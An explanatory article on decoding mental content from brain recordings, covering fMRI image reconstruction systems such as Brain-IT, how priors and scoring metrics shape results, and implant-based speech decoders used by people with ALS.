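# Decoding mental content from brain recordings, and what an AI system would need to use it

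## How a brain recording is turned into a guess about mental content

Brain decoding means inferring what a person sees, hears, imagines or tries to say from a recording of their brain activity. A model called a decoder takes the recording as input and outputs a guess, which can be a category such as "face", a choice from a list of photographs, a sentence or a complete picture. Neuroscientists use decoders to study how the brain represents the world, and clinical teams use them to help people who cannot speak because of paralysis communicate. Most of these systems have the same basic components.

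### What the recordings measure

Four recording methods supply nearly all the data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in the blood, which changes over several seconds after neurons in a region become active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and returns one activity value for each. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp. Both follow activity millisecond by millisecond, though the skull blurs the EEG signal. Implants are electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain to record the electrical activity of nearby neurons.

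*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods across published studies. One fMRI study of language took an image of the brain every two seconds, in voxels 2.6 millimetres across. A speaker says several words in two seconds, so each image mixes the responses to all of them. One implant study sampled 256 microelectrodes 30,000 times a second, but every electrode was in a single area of cortex that controls speech movements. Sensor placement therefore limits what a decoder can recover, because no algorithm can make up for tissue that the sensors did not sample.

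### From recording to picture or sentence

Researchers start building a decoder with calibration, recording a person's brain activity when the content is already known. In *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI*, Yıldız and Urgen (2026) released a teaching version of a modern image decoder whose steps are typical. Their data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of recordings from volunteers who looked at thousands of photographs over dozens of scanning sessions. For one volunteer, they used 8,640 photographs to fit the decoder, 300 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. Speech researchers similarly record a person listening to a story with a known transcript or trying to say a sentence shown on a screen. When the person is asked to say a sentence, the researchers know what the person should be saying but have no proof that the person complied.

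Researchers then clean the raw signal. The Natural Scenes Dataset already provides one response strength per voxel for each viewing, and Yıldız and Urgen kept only the voxels that respond to visual input, about 15,700 of roughly 200,000. Electrical recordings also pick up eye movements, muscle activity and, in some implants, vibration from the speaker's own voice. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of EEG experiments, which found that removing such artefacts can lower a decoder's accuracy. This suggests that part of the original accuracy came from sources other than the brain.

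The decoder then maps voxels to content. There is too little data to predict a photograph's pixels directly. A small colour image has nearly 200,000 pixel values, which leaves about 0.04 training photographs for each number the decoder has to predict. Researchers therefore predict an embedding, a list of numbers that an AI model uses to represent an image, word or sentence, with similar items getting similar lists. Yıldız and Urgen use embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which describes each photograph in 1,024 numbers. CLIP gives similar lists to photographs of two different dogs in different places.

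The basic tool for this mapping is ridge regression. Let X be a table with one row per training photograph and one column per voxel, and let Y hold the matching embeddings. Ridge regression finds the table of weights W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and researchers choose its strength, λ, by checking which value predicts best on the tuning photographs. The solution has a closed form,

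W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. For a new recording x, the predicted embedding is the product xW. The penalty matters because W contains about 16 million weights here and only 8,640 photographs are available to set them. Without it, infinitely many choices of W would fit the training data exactly, noise included, and most would fail on a new photograph. Many teams now replace ridge regression with a small neural network, which can also capture non-linear relations.

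The last step turns the embedding into an image or text. For images, this step usually uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise or a rough image and refines it in steps. Yıldız and Urgen decode a second list of 4,096 numbers that captures layout and colour, and convert it into a blurry image. The generator starts from that image, which determines where things are, while the CLIP embedding guides what they become. Only the mapping from voxels involves brain data. The generator was already trained on other people's photographs, and Yıldız and Urgen caution that a plausible picture does not show that every visible detail came from the scan.

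Language decoders work similarly. Implant systems for paralysed people often estimate the probability of each phoneme (a unit of speech sound) from moment to moment, and a language model turns these estimates into the most likely words. Decoders for slower signals such as fMRI tend to estimate meaning, and the language model supplies the wording. Their output can keep the gist of a sentence but lose a name or a "not".

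Researchers then test the decoder on recordings they held back, and how they divide the data affects what the score means. Yang and colleagues warn of this with an EEG study of five silently imagined words. The decoder recognised 45.5% of words when the experimenters presented each word in its own block, but accuracy fell to chance when they changed the order. Recordings drift over a session, so a decoder can appear to recognise words when it has learned to distinguish early recordings from late ones.

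### Brain evidence and prior expectation

A decoder of this kind draws on the recording and on what it expects before any recording arrives. Bayes' rule states how the two should combine:

p(content | recording) ∝ p(recording | content) × p(content)

The left side is the probability of each possible content, given the recording. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of getting this recording if the person was seeing or saying that content. The second is the prior, the probability of the content before anyone looks at the recording. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) laid out this framework for brain scans in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*. They stress that the prior is independent of brain activity and reflects only how often things occur.

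The likelihood comes from an encoding model, which runs the other way from a decoder and predicts brain activity from a picture, sound or text. If a person sees the same picture many times, the recordings scatter around a typical pattern, and Naselaris and colleagues describe the scatter with a Gaussian, or bell curve:

p(r | s) ∝ exp[−½ (r − r̂(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂(s))]

Here r is the recording, r̂(s) is the pattern that the encoding model predicts for picture s, and Σ describes the noise in the voxels. The likelihood drops as the recording differs more from the prediction, and a mismatch in a noisy voxel counts for less than one in a quiet voxel. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* (2023) applies the formula fairly directly. Its encoding model predicts the response to every image in a large library, and the reconstruction is an average of the images that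 make the recording most likely. The library acts as the prior, since only images in it can contribute to the reconstruction.

The prior can strongly affect the guess, as an invented example shows. A volunteer looks at a photograph of a seal from an album in which 80% of the pictures show dogs, 15% seals and 5% wolves. The scan is noisy.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood (relative) | Product | Probability after the scan |
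|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.160 | 64% |
| Seal | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 30% |
| Wolf | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 6% |

The brain evidence favours the seal over the dog by 2.5 to 1, but the decoder still outputs a dog. With an image generator attached, it would output a sharp, convincing picture of a dog. A cleaner scan, with relative likelihoods of 0.02 for the dog, 0.90 for the seal and 0.08 for the wolf, would raise the seal to 87%. If the album has these proportions, a prior that favours dogs produces the fewest errors overall. But it makes errors more likely when the person has something unusual in mind, which in language includes rare names and unexpected refusals. In modern systems the prior often has no explicit formula and is built into the generator or language model, so it is harder to see how much it contributes to the output.

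### Classifying, identifying and reconstructing

Decoders also differ in how constrained their answers are. In classification, the decoder assigns the recording to one of a few fixed categories, such as birds, chairs or teapots, after training on examples of each. Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) called this insufficient for perception, which has far too many possible states to record each one. In identification, the decoder picks a specific item from a known set of candidates. The items can be absent from its training data, but the set must include the right answer. In reconstruction, the decoder produces the picture or sentence itself without a list of candidates. This is the least constrained task, and the one in which the prior can fill the most gaps.

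Researchers took up these tasks roughly in order. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, scanned two of the paper's authors while they viewed 1,750 photographs. For each voxel, the team fitted an encoding model that predicted activity from simple edge-like patterns of different positions, orientations and sizes. They then showed 120 new photographs and, for each scan, picked the photograph whose predicted activity matched best. This worked for 92% of the images in one person and 72% in the other, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Those scans were averaged over 13 viewings; with single viewings, the rates were 51% and 32%. A year later, Naselaris and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, reconstructed natural photographs and showed how much the prior contributed. Researchers then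 switched from decoding hand-designed features to decoding features from deep neural networks. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of fMRI to Image Reconstruction*, describe how early direct reconstructions often came out as nonsense, and how researchers turned to trained image generators, most recently diffusion models, to improve them.

### How researchers score a guess

An accuracy figure should be reported with its chance level, the score that guessing would reach. Chance is one divided by the number of candidates if they are equally common, but it can be much higher if they aren't. In the album above, a decoder that ignores the scan and always answers "dog" is right 80% of the time. Small tests can also mislead, because random guessing gets 13 or more of 20 two-way choices right about one time in eight. A score of 65% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the decoder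 beats chance.

Many image studies report two-way comparisons, in which the decoder chooses between the true item and one random distractor, so chance is 50%. In retrieval, the decoder must pick the true item from a larger pool, and chance is 0.1% for a pool of 1,000. A score of 95% is much harder to reach in retrieval. A decoder that scores 95% on two-way comparisons ranks one distractor in twenty above the true item, which is about 50 of 999 distractors on average. How often the true item comes first depends on whether the errors are spread evenly or are concentrated in a few bad recordings. If the match scores of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width, the true item comes first about 19% of the time. Under the same assumption, a decoder with 95% retrieval accuracy from a pool of 1,000 would score above 99.9% on two-way comparisons.

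In Yıldız and Urgen's tests on real brain scans, a neural network scored 98.63% on two-way comparisons and retrieved the right photograph from 300 candidates 45.67% of the time. Ridge regression scored 92.44% and 17.0% on the same tests. The network's lead is small on two-way comparisons, but it retrieves the right photograph more than two and a half times as often. Some studies count a retrieval as correct if the true item is anywhere in the top ten, which raises chance accuracy to 4% with 250 candidates and to 20% with 50.

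For sentences the standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the true sentence. If a person tries to say "I do not want the soup" and the decoder outputs "I do want the soup", one of six words is missing and the WER is 17%, although the meaning has reversed. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to letters, so "soap" for "soup" counts as one wrong letter instead of a whole wrong word. Because additions count as errors, both rates can exceed 100%.

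When the goal is to recover the gist, researchers often report overlap or similarity scores. BLEU-1 measures how many individual words the output shares with the true text, and BERTScore compares the two through embeddings. A decoder can score well above zero on these measures without recovering any content from the recording. One MEG decoder that Yang and colleagues discuss reached a BERTScore of 0.830 on sentences a person had heard and 0.819 on noise. Its word error rate was 192.5%.

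### Perceived, attempted, imagined and believed content

A score also applies to only one kind of content. Perceived content is what a person sees, hears or reads, and it is the easiest to study because the experimenter controls exactly what is presented and when. Attempted speech is trying to speak, whether or not sound comes out, and it engages the brain areas that plan and drive mouth and throat movements. Imagined content includes mental images and inner speech, which is words a person imagines without trying to speak them. The experimenter can tell the person what to imagine but cannot observe whether, or exactly when, the person does it.

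Success in decoding one kind of mental content does not guarantee success with another, even in the same people with the same electrodes. Yang and colleagues report a study of five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain, in which a decoder tried to tell pairs of words apart. Its accuracy averaged 89% when participants heard the words, 86% when they spoke them aloud, and 58% when they only imagined them, with chance at 50%. Recordings from the motor cortex of four other people showed related word patterns for heard, attempted and inner speech, though the patterns were weaker for inner speech. This overlap gives researchers a reason to try transferring a decoder from one kind to another, but they need to test each transfer separately.

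A person can have a sentence in mind without believing it, so decoding the sentence is not enough to decode the belief. Suppose two engineers read the words "the bridge is safe", and only one of them agrees. A flawless decoder of perceived language would output the same sentence for both. If the doubter said the sentence aloud as a lie, or rehearsed it silently, flawless decoders of attempted and inner speech would also output the sentence without the doubt. To decode the belief itself, researchers would need recordings labelled with what each person actually believes, and those labels depend largely on what people report or how they behave.

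## Reconstructing what a person is looking at

Decoders recover still photographs better than any other visual content. In 2019, a team in Kyoto produced reconstructions that looked more like abstract paintings, but human judges could still match each one to the original photograph. Three years later, Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto connected brain scans to Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, and many of the resulting pictures closely resembled what the volunteers had seen. But Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan* reported at the time that each model worked for only one person and needed a huge number of scans of that person's brain.

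Newer systems are more accurate and need less data from each person. A good example is Brain-IT, which a group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel presented in April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's steps in enough detail to trace which parts of the final picture depend on the scan.

### The recordings behind most image decoders

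Brain-IT and most competing methods are trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset. For this dataset, eight volunteers each viewed up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the public COCO collection, over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner. Most hospital scanners have a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla, and a stronger field allows smaller voxels. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that the voxels in this dataset are 1.8 millimetres wide.

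Each photograph appeared for three seconds, and the volunteer reported whether it had appeared earlier in the experiment. Each session had 750 trials, so 40 sessions produced 30,000 recordings, or three for each of 10,000 photographs. Only four of the eight volunteers finished every session, according to *BrainJanus* (2026), another decoder trained on the dataset. Most published scores, including Brain-IT's, are averages over those four people.

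About 1,000 of the photographs were the same for all eight volunteers, and researchers hold these back for testing. *Neurons++* (2026), a decoder for images and video, follows the common practice of averaging the recordings from repeated viewings of each test photograph. Averaging removes noise that a decoder would have to handle if the person saw something only once.

### From voxels to a picture

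Brain-IT uses about 40,000 voxels per person, mostly from visual areas. These voxels do not line up from one brain to the next, so a decoder that reads a scan as one long list of values has to learn each person's list separately. Beliy and colleagues instead group voxels by what they respond to. Some respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and others to faces or bodies, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*. An encoding model that the same laboratory built earlier learns a list of numbers for each voxel, summarising what drives its activity. A standard clustering method then sorts the voxels of all eight volunteers into 128 clusters by how similar their lists are.

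Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, condenses each cluster into a single list of 512 numbers called a brain token. Leaving out some learned rescaling, the token for cluster c is

t_c = Σ_v α_cv · a_v · e_v

where the sum runs over the voxels in the cluster. The activity of voxel v in this scan is a_v, a single number. The 512 numbers in e_v describe the voxel's role, and the weight α_cv determines how much it contributes to the token. Everything in the network except e_v is the same for all people. Further layers combine information across the 128 tokens and use it to predict features of the photograph.

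The team trained two versions of this transformer. The first predicts semantic features as 256 CLIP embeddings, one for each patch of the photograph. Simpler decoders use a single embedding for the whole photograph, which contains less information about where things are. The second version predicts layout features from VGG, an older image-recognition network whose early layers respond to edges, textures and colours.

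Brain-IT then converts the layout features into a coarse image. It uses a small image-producing network, f, which starts with random weights θ and a random input z, and adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ_l ‖φ_l(f_θ(z)) − φ̂_l‖²

Here φ̂_l stands for the features of VGG layer l that the transformer predicted from the scan, and φ_l(f_θ(z)) for the features that VGG computes from the coarse image. After 2,000 rounds of adjustment, the result is a 112 × 112 pixel image whose VGG features are close to the predicted ones. Many images could have similar features, but the small network's structure makes smooth, natural-looking ones more likely. This step therefore also has a prior, although it is weaker than that of a trained image generator.

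A diffusion model then refines the coarse image into a detailed picture, guided by the semantic features. Brain-IT first adds moderate noise to the coarse image, leaving enough of the layout to constrain where objects and colours end up. Finally, a second image generator smooths textures and corrects details such as a cat's eyes. These details probably come more from the generator's training than from the scan.

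The encoding model can also generate extra training data for the decoder. Thirty thousand recordings per person is still little data for a network of this size, so Beliy and colleagues used the encoding model to predict brain responses to about 120,000 more COCO photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner, and added these artificial pairs to the real ones. The added pairs show the decoder many more kinds of picture, although they contain no new brain measurements. They raised the pixel correlation (defined below) from 0.365 to 0.386.

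### What the scores show

Researchers compare reconstructions on eight standard scores, but four are enough to show the pattern. Pixel correlation compares the original and the reconstruction pixel by pixel, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark. The two-way CLIP score is accuracy on two-way comparisons, with similarity measured by CLIP embeddings. SwAV distance measures how far apart the two images are in the features of another image-recognition network, so lower is better.

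The table lists Brain-IT with the 2023 system by Takagi and Nishimoto and three later ones, NeuroVLA, MindEye2 and MindTuner. All the figures come from the Brain-IT paper, which took most of the other systems' scores from earlier publications. Some of those systems had slightly less training data and were tested on 982 photographs instead of 1,000.

| System | Scans from the person | Pixel correlation | SSIM | Two-way CLIP | SwAV distance |
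|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | Full set | 0.246 | 0.410 | 82.1% | 0.504 |
| NeuroVLA | Full set | 0.265 | 0.357 | 97.5% | 0.321 |
| MindEye2 | Full set | 0.322 | 0.431 | 93.0% | 0.344 |
| MindTuner | Full set | 0.322 | 0.421 | 93.8% | 0.340 |
| Brain-IT | Full set | 0.386 | 0.486 | 96.4% | 0.320 |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 0.419 | 79.2% | 0.468 |
| MindTuner | 1 hour | 0.224 | 0.420 | 83.5% | 0.440 |
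| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 0.331 | 0.473 | 93.0% | 0.370 |

With the full set of scans, Brain-IT leads on seven of the eight standard scores and comes second to NeuroVLA on two-way CLIP. Its advantage is clearest in layout, but a pixel correlation of 0.386 means that the reconstruction accounts for only about 15% of the variation in pixel values. The pictures look better than you would expect from this figure, because moving a giraffe slightly to the left can ruin the pixel match without changing how a viewer would describe the scene. Structural similarity, by contrast, is too forgiving. The 2023 system beats NeuroVLA on it while doing far worse on content, and the usual version ignores colour.

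Beliy and colleagues say the two-way CLIP score misleadingly makes the problem look nearly solved, so they also report a harder test for one volunteer, in which each reconstruction is matched against a pool of 1,000 photographs. The right photograph was the closest match for 39.3% of Brain-IT's reconstructions, compared with 25.5% for the best of three rivals. This is a large improvement, but a wrong photograph was still a closer match for about six in ten.

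Even the harder test mostly compares scenes that have little in common, such as a kitchen and a ski slope, which is a different problem from telling apart two kitchens. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026), which scanned one of its own authors, included pairs of similar scenes, such as two lighthouses, to test this but left their analysis for later.

Separate tests of Brain-IT's parts show a trade-off between accuracy and realism. The coarse image alone has a pixel correlation of 0.438, higher than the finished picture's 0.386, but its two-way CLIP score is only 85.8%. The diffusion model makes the content much easier to recognise but moves some pixels further from the image the person saw, so the coarse image is a better guide to where the bright and dark areas were.

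In the same tests, grouping voxels by their position in the brain instead of their function lowered pixel correlation only to 0.378 and the two-way CLIP score to 95.6%. Using eight clusters instead of 128 lowered the scores about as much. Both variants still beat MindEye2 and MindTuner on these two scores, so functional clusters cannot explain most of Brain-IT's lead over those models.

### Learning a new person from an hour of scans

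Sharing most of the network makes it easier to adapt Brain-IT to a new person. The team first adapts the encoding model to the new person's scans, which gives each voxel a description and a cluster. They then freeze the rest of Brain-IT and adjust only the voxel descriptions, e_v. These contain about 20 million numbers, far more than an hour of recordings could determine alone, so the encoding model supplies starting values and its artificial pairs serve as additional training examples.

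With one hour of scans, Brain-IT roughly equals MindEye2 trained on the full set. Their two-way CLIP scores are identical, and Brain-IT is slightly better on pixel correlation but worse on SwAV distance. MindEye2 and MindTuner can also work from one hour of scans, though much less accurately. This contradicts Michal Irani, who leads the Brain-IT group and whom Jeffay (2026) quotes in *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel* as saying that every other model needs dozens of hours to learn a new person.

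The team also tried less than an hour, for one volunteer only:

| Scans from volunteer 1 | Pixel correlation | Two-way CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.336 | 91.3% |
| 30 minutes | 0.378 | 93.3% |
| 1 hour | 0.396 | 94.7% |

This volunteer is unusually easy to decode, with a one-hour pixel correlation of 0.396 compared with a four-person average of 0.331, so 15 minutes of data would probably give worse results for most people. The 15-minute figure also seems too low, because the paper equates it with 450 recordings, which would take at least 22 minutes at three seconds per photograph.

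The "new" person in these experiments was another volunteer from the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had passed the same screening and looked at the same kind of photographs in the same scanner. Brain-IT needed few additional scans under those conditions, but the experiments did not test it with a different scanner or an unwilling person.

### Asking questions about the picture

A reconstructed picture makes it hard to tell what a decoder has recovered, because the generator has to draw every part of the scene whether or not the scan contains information about it. Specific questions reveal more. *Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) feeds brain tokens into a language model that normally answers questions about images. Given a scan and a question such as "What animal is in the picture?", the system answers in words without drawing anything.

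The model that answers directly from brain scans got 57.0% right on a general set of questions about photographs, using scans from one volunteer. When the team instead gave Brain-IT's reconstructions to the original question-answering model, it got 52.8% right. Answering directly from the scan worked better than reconstructing the picture first, perhaps because the image generator has to fill in details that the scan doesn't determine. The original model got 72.3% right with the actual photographs, so some of the errors come from the questions or the language model rather than the brain data.

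To find out which kinds of detail can be decoded, the team created a second set of questions, with about 20 per photograph, across 20 categories. An AI model described each photograph, templates turned the descriptions into questions and answers, and a second model checked the objects and counts. The answers treated as correct are therefore mostly a model's judgement, and some will be wrong. As a baseline, the team ran the decoder with the question but no brain data. The table gives averages over four volunteers for 14 kinds of question.

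| Question about the photograph | With the scan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a person? | 93.3% | 47.8% |
| Is the scene indoors or outdoors? | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| Is there an animal? | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Is there a plant? | 78.7% | 56.5% |
| Is the object in the foreground or background? | 73.6% | 33.0% |
| How many are there? | 71.6% | 41.9% |
| Which vehicle is it? | 70.7% | 28.9% |
| What is the person doing? | 66–76% | 7.9% |
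| Which animal is it? | 62.3% | 7.7% |
| Where does the scene take place? | 60.2% | 2.5% |
| What is the person holding? | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Which food is it? | 54.0% | 21.0% |
| What pose is the person in? | 54–62% | 38.6% |
| What colour is it? | 47.8% | 41.8% |

For actions and poses, the averages in the main text don't match the per-person results in the appendix, so the table shows both as a range.

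The right-hand column is a weak baseline. A model built to use brain data can behave strangely without it, as the score of zero for held objects suggests, and always giving the most common answer would score higher. The team removed questions for which one answer was correct more than 70% of the time, but a good guesser could still score well above the figures in the table. The gap between the columns therefore overstates what the scan contributes, especially where the baseline is close to zero.

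Beliy and colleagues conclude that fMRI mainly captures coarse categories, because yes-or-no questions score much higher than open ones. Raw accuracy exaggerates this difference, since an open question has many more possible wrong answers. When yes and no are equally likely, an answer that is always right provides one bit of information, and one that is right 90% of the time provides about half a bit. Suppose the photographs showed ten equally common animals and the errors were spread evenly. Naming the animal correctly 62% of the time would then provide about 1.2 bits, more than twice as much information about what the person saw, despite the lower accuracy.

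Colour is the clearest weakness, with the scan adding only six percentage points. This is surprising because Irani has said that earlier image decoders were weak on composition and colour, and that Brain-IT improves on both. The two findings may be compatible. Brain-IT has a separate branch for layout features, which can capture a blue sky or a brown desk as a large patch of colour. Brain-IT-VQA lacks this branch, and its questions are about the colour of a particular object.

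The team also tested which parts of the brain the answers depend on by hiding random sets of voxel clusters 10,000 times and measuring how accuracy changed for each category. Answers about what a person was holding depended on a few small regions, while answers about food depended on areas spread across the lower part of the visual system. The team presents this as a demonstration, not a definitive map. If the pattern holds, recordings from only one patch of visual cortex would be enough to answer some kinds of question but not others.

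### Which details are reliable

Both Brain-IT papers suggest that the most reliable parts of a reconstruction are the general type of scene and whether it contains people or animals. The rough layout is usually right as well. In the failures that the Brain-IT paper shows, the system gets either the content or the layout approximately right, but not both.

The decoder is less reliable at counting, getting more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because the team added counting questions about objects that were absent, and noticing that there are no dogs is simpler than telling three dogs from four.

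Individual faces are even harder to reconstruct. *fMRI2Face* (2026), which introduces a dataset for reconstructing faces from video, describes face reconstruction as notably less consistent than scene reconstruction. Brain-IT's final step also corrects facial details without a separate measurement of the face. A sharp face in a Brain-IT picture is therefore good evidence that the volunteer saw a person, but not of who that person was.

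Neither paper gives a separate score for how well its method recovers text, such as the words on a street sign. An image generator can easily draw plausible lettering that the person never saw, so legible words in a reconstruction would need a separate test before anyone relied on them.

### From photographs to video

Video is harder because fMRI is slow. Irani, quoted in 财联社's Chinese news report *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), points out that a video's picture changes dozens of times a second, while one fMRI scan takes about two seconds. At 25 frames a second, each scan covers about 50 frames, and the blood response blurs them further. *Bridging Brain and Semantics* (2026) adds that the signal is noisy. Averaging over many viewings would help, but that is impossible for something a person sees only once.

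Most video decoders extend the approach used for photographs. They predict semantic embeddings from the scan and pass them to a video generator, sometimes with a separate estimate of the motion. *SemVideo* (2026) reports that in earlier systems, objects often change appearance between frames, and movement is often jerky or in the wrong direction. SemVideo uses descriptions of the scene at several levels of detail to keep objects consistent, and a separate decoder to predict motion. It outperformed earlier systems on two public datasets of brain recordings from people watching video clips.

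*Neurons++*, released in October 2026, handles photographs and video in a single framework. Better models of this kind can use more of the information in each scan, but the scanner is no faster, so the video generator still has to supply most of the movement between scans. Smooth motion in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of what moved and when.

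## Decoding attempted speech and typing with implants

Implants avoid the slowness of fMRI, which is the main obstacle to decoding video. They also allow the most accurate decoders of any kind. In the best tests, a man who can no longer speak intelligibly tries to say a sentence, and the decoder gets more than 99% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. The decoder uses the commands his brain sends to his muscles. These commands are strong and precisely timed, and he produces them on purpose.

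### Why motor cortex works so well

Motor cortex is the strip of brain that sends movement commands to the muscles. To say a word, it must send commands to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx in the right order, within fractions of a second. It still produces these commands even when disease or injury stops them from reaching the muscles properly. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, recorded these commands in a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. She could still make sounds, but she could not speak intelligibly.

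A simple classifier picked the right one of 33 face and mouth movements 92% of the time, using one second of activity from a small area next to primary motor cortex. It scored 62% on 39 phonemes and 94% on 50 words. Its accuracy was below 12% on all three tests when it used signals from part of Broca's area, which neuroscientists have traditionally linked to speech production. Signals for the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx were mixed together, so an electrode array 3.2 millimetres wide could pick up all of them. Years after paralysis began, consonants that need similar mouth movements had similar neural patterns.

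### From spikes to sentences

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the full decoding process for another participant, a man with ALS. His electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer counts the spikes and measures the signal's power on each of 256 electrodes, which gives 512 numbers. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to output a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, for silence, and for a "blank" that adds no new phoneme.

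Training this network is awkward, because nobody knows exactly when an unintelligible speaker attempts each phoneme. The researchers only know the sentence. They therefore use a method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all possible timings:

P(phonemes | recording) = Σ_a Π_t p_t(a_t)

Here a is one way of spreading the phonemes over the time steps, a_t is its entry at step t, and p_t(a_t) is the probability the network gives that entry. For the word "no" over four steps, "N, N, O, O" and "N, blank, blank, O" both count as correct, and training raises the total probability of all the correct timings.

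A language model then helps find the most likely sentence. In simplified form, the software searches for the word sequence W with the highest value of

log P_brain(W) + α · log P_language(W)

The first term measures how well the phonemes of W fit the network's output, and the second measures how likely the sentence is in English. The weight α sets how much influence the language model has. This is a practical version of Bayes' rule, with the language model as the prior.

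Words appear on the screen about a fifth of a second after the man attempts them. Once he stops, a larger language model rescores the best candidate sentences, and the final text typically appears 1.8 seconds later, or about five seconds later for sentences of 20 words or more. Software can then read the text aloud in a voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness.

In the 2023 results, the language model corrected many of the network's errors. The network alone got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If those errors were independent, about 58% of four-phoneme words would contain at least one, but the final word error rate was 23.8%. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate fell to 9.1% even though the phoneme error rate was slightly higher, at 21.4%, so the improvement came from the narrower prior and not from a better recording. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*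 (Khanday, 2026) used no external language model. Its decoder got 23.8% of characters wrong, and its most common mistake was misplacing word boundaries.

### From one word in four wrong to one in forty

The woman in Willett and colleagues' study communicated at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for an implant. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. In the same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to reach 78 words a minute. Their decoder had a vocabulary of 1,024 words and a word error rate of 25.5%, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). It also produced a synthetic voice and animated an avatar's face. Both systems got about one word in four wrong, which is too many for everyday use.

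Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Davis, reported a much lower error rate in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. On the first day, they trained the decoder on 30 minutes of their participant's attempted speech, and it got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training data, they expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words and the error was 9.8%. It later settled at 2.5%.

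Extra electrodes explain only part of this. Willett and colleagues had estimated that doubling the number of electrodes multiplies the error rate by about 0.57. The Davis participant had twice as many in the speech area, which would have cut the error rate from 23.8% to about 14%. The man also spoke at half the woman's speed, 32 words a minute, which gave the decoder more time for each phoneme. The two may have differed in other ways, and one participant per study is too few to separate the causes.

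### Two years of daily use

The same man, Casey Harrell, later used the system without the researchers. From the tenth month after surgery, his carers could connect it in about 20 minutes, and he then used it for up to 19 hours at a stretch. By June 2026, Card and colleagues had reported more than 3,800 hours of use at home, during which he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. His earlier options, an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse, had allowed six or seven words a minute. He kept a full-time job, and he also moved a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, which the team decoded from the same electrodes.

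According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), the system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests, and Harrell rated 92% of his everyday sentences as accurate or mostly correct. Of the everyday sentences, 53.3% were right the first time, Harrell corrected another 12.9%, and 26.1% were mostly correct, which for him meant roughly two-thirds or more of the words were right.

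His sentences averaged about 11 words. If they had all been that long and errors were independent, the 99.2% word accuracy of the best controlled tests would have made roughly 92% of them flawless. Under the same assumptions, a rate of 53% corresponds to a word accuracy of about 94%. The gap is partly because the team installed its most accurate decoder only on day 600, after most of the home use. Fatigue, topic and long utterances also contributed.

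Speaking style also affected speed and accuracy. Harrell gradually stopped making sounds and only mouthed the words, which was faster and tired him less. When he copied sentences from a screen, he reached over 99% accuracy with his voice, at 31 words a minute. Mouthing them gave 96.5% at 50 words a minute, so the headline speed and accuracy come from different conditions.

### Keeping up with a drifting signal

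The signal that an electrode records changes over time, for example when the electrode shifts slightly in the tissue, so a decoder fitted on Monday may be less accurate on Friday. Willett and colleagues therefore retrained their decoder each day using 260 to 480 new sentences. Recording and retraining took 140 minutes on average. When they reanalysed the data without training on any sentences from the test day, the word error rate rose from 23.8% to 30%.

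Harrell's decoder recalibrates in the background. It rescales the incoming signal using the last few sentences, and it learns a small correction for each new day once he has produced five or six sentences. It then keeps training on a mix of new and older sentences, and keeps a change only if accuracy improves on sentences held back for checking. He reads at most 20 prompted sentences at the start of the day. The rest of the training data comes from his own conversation, because he marks which sentences came out correctly, and the calibration burden stays low only if he keeps doing this.

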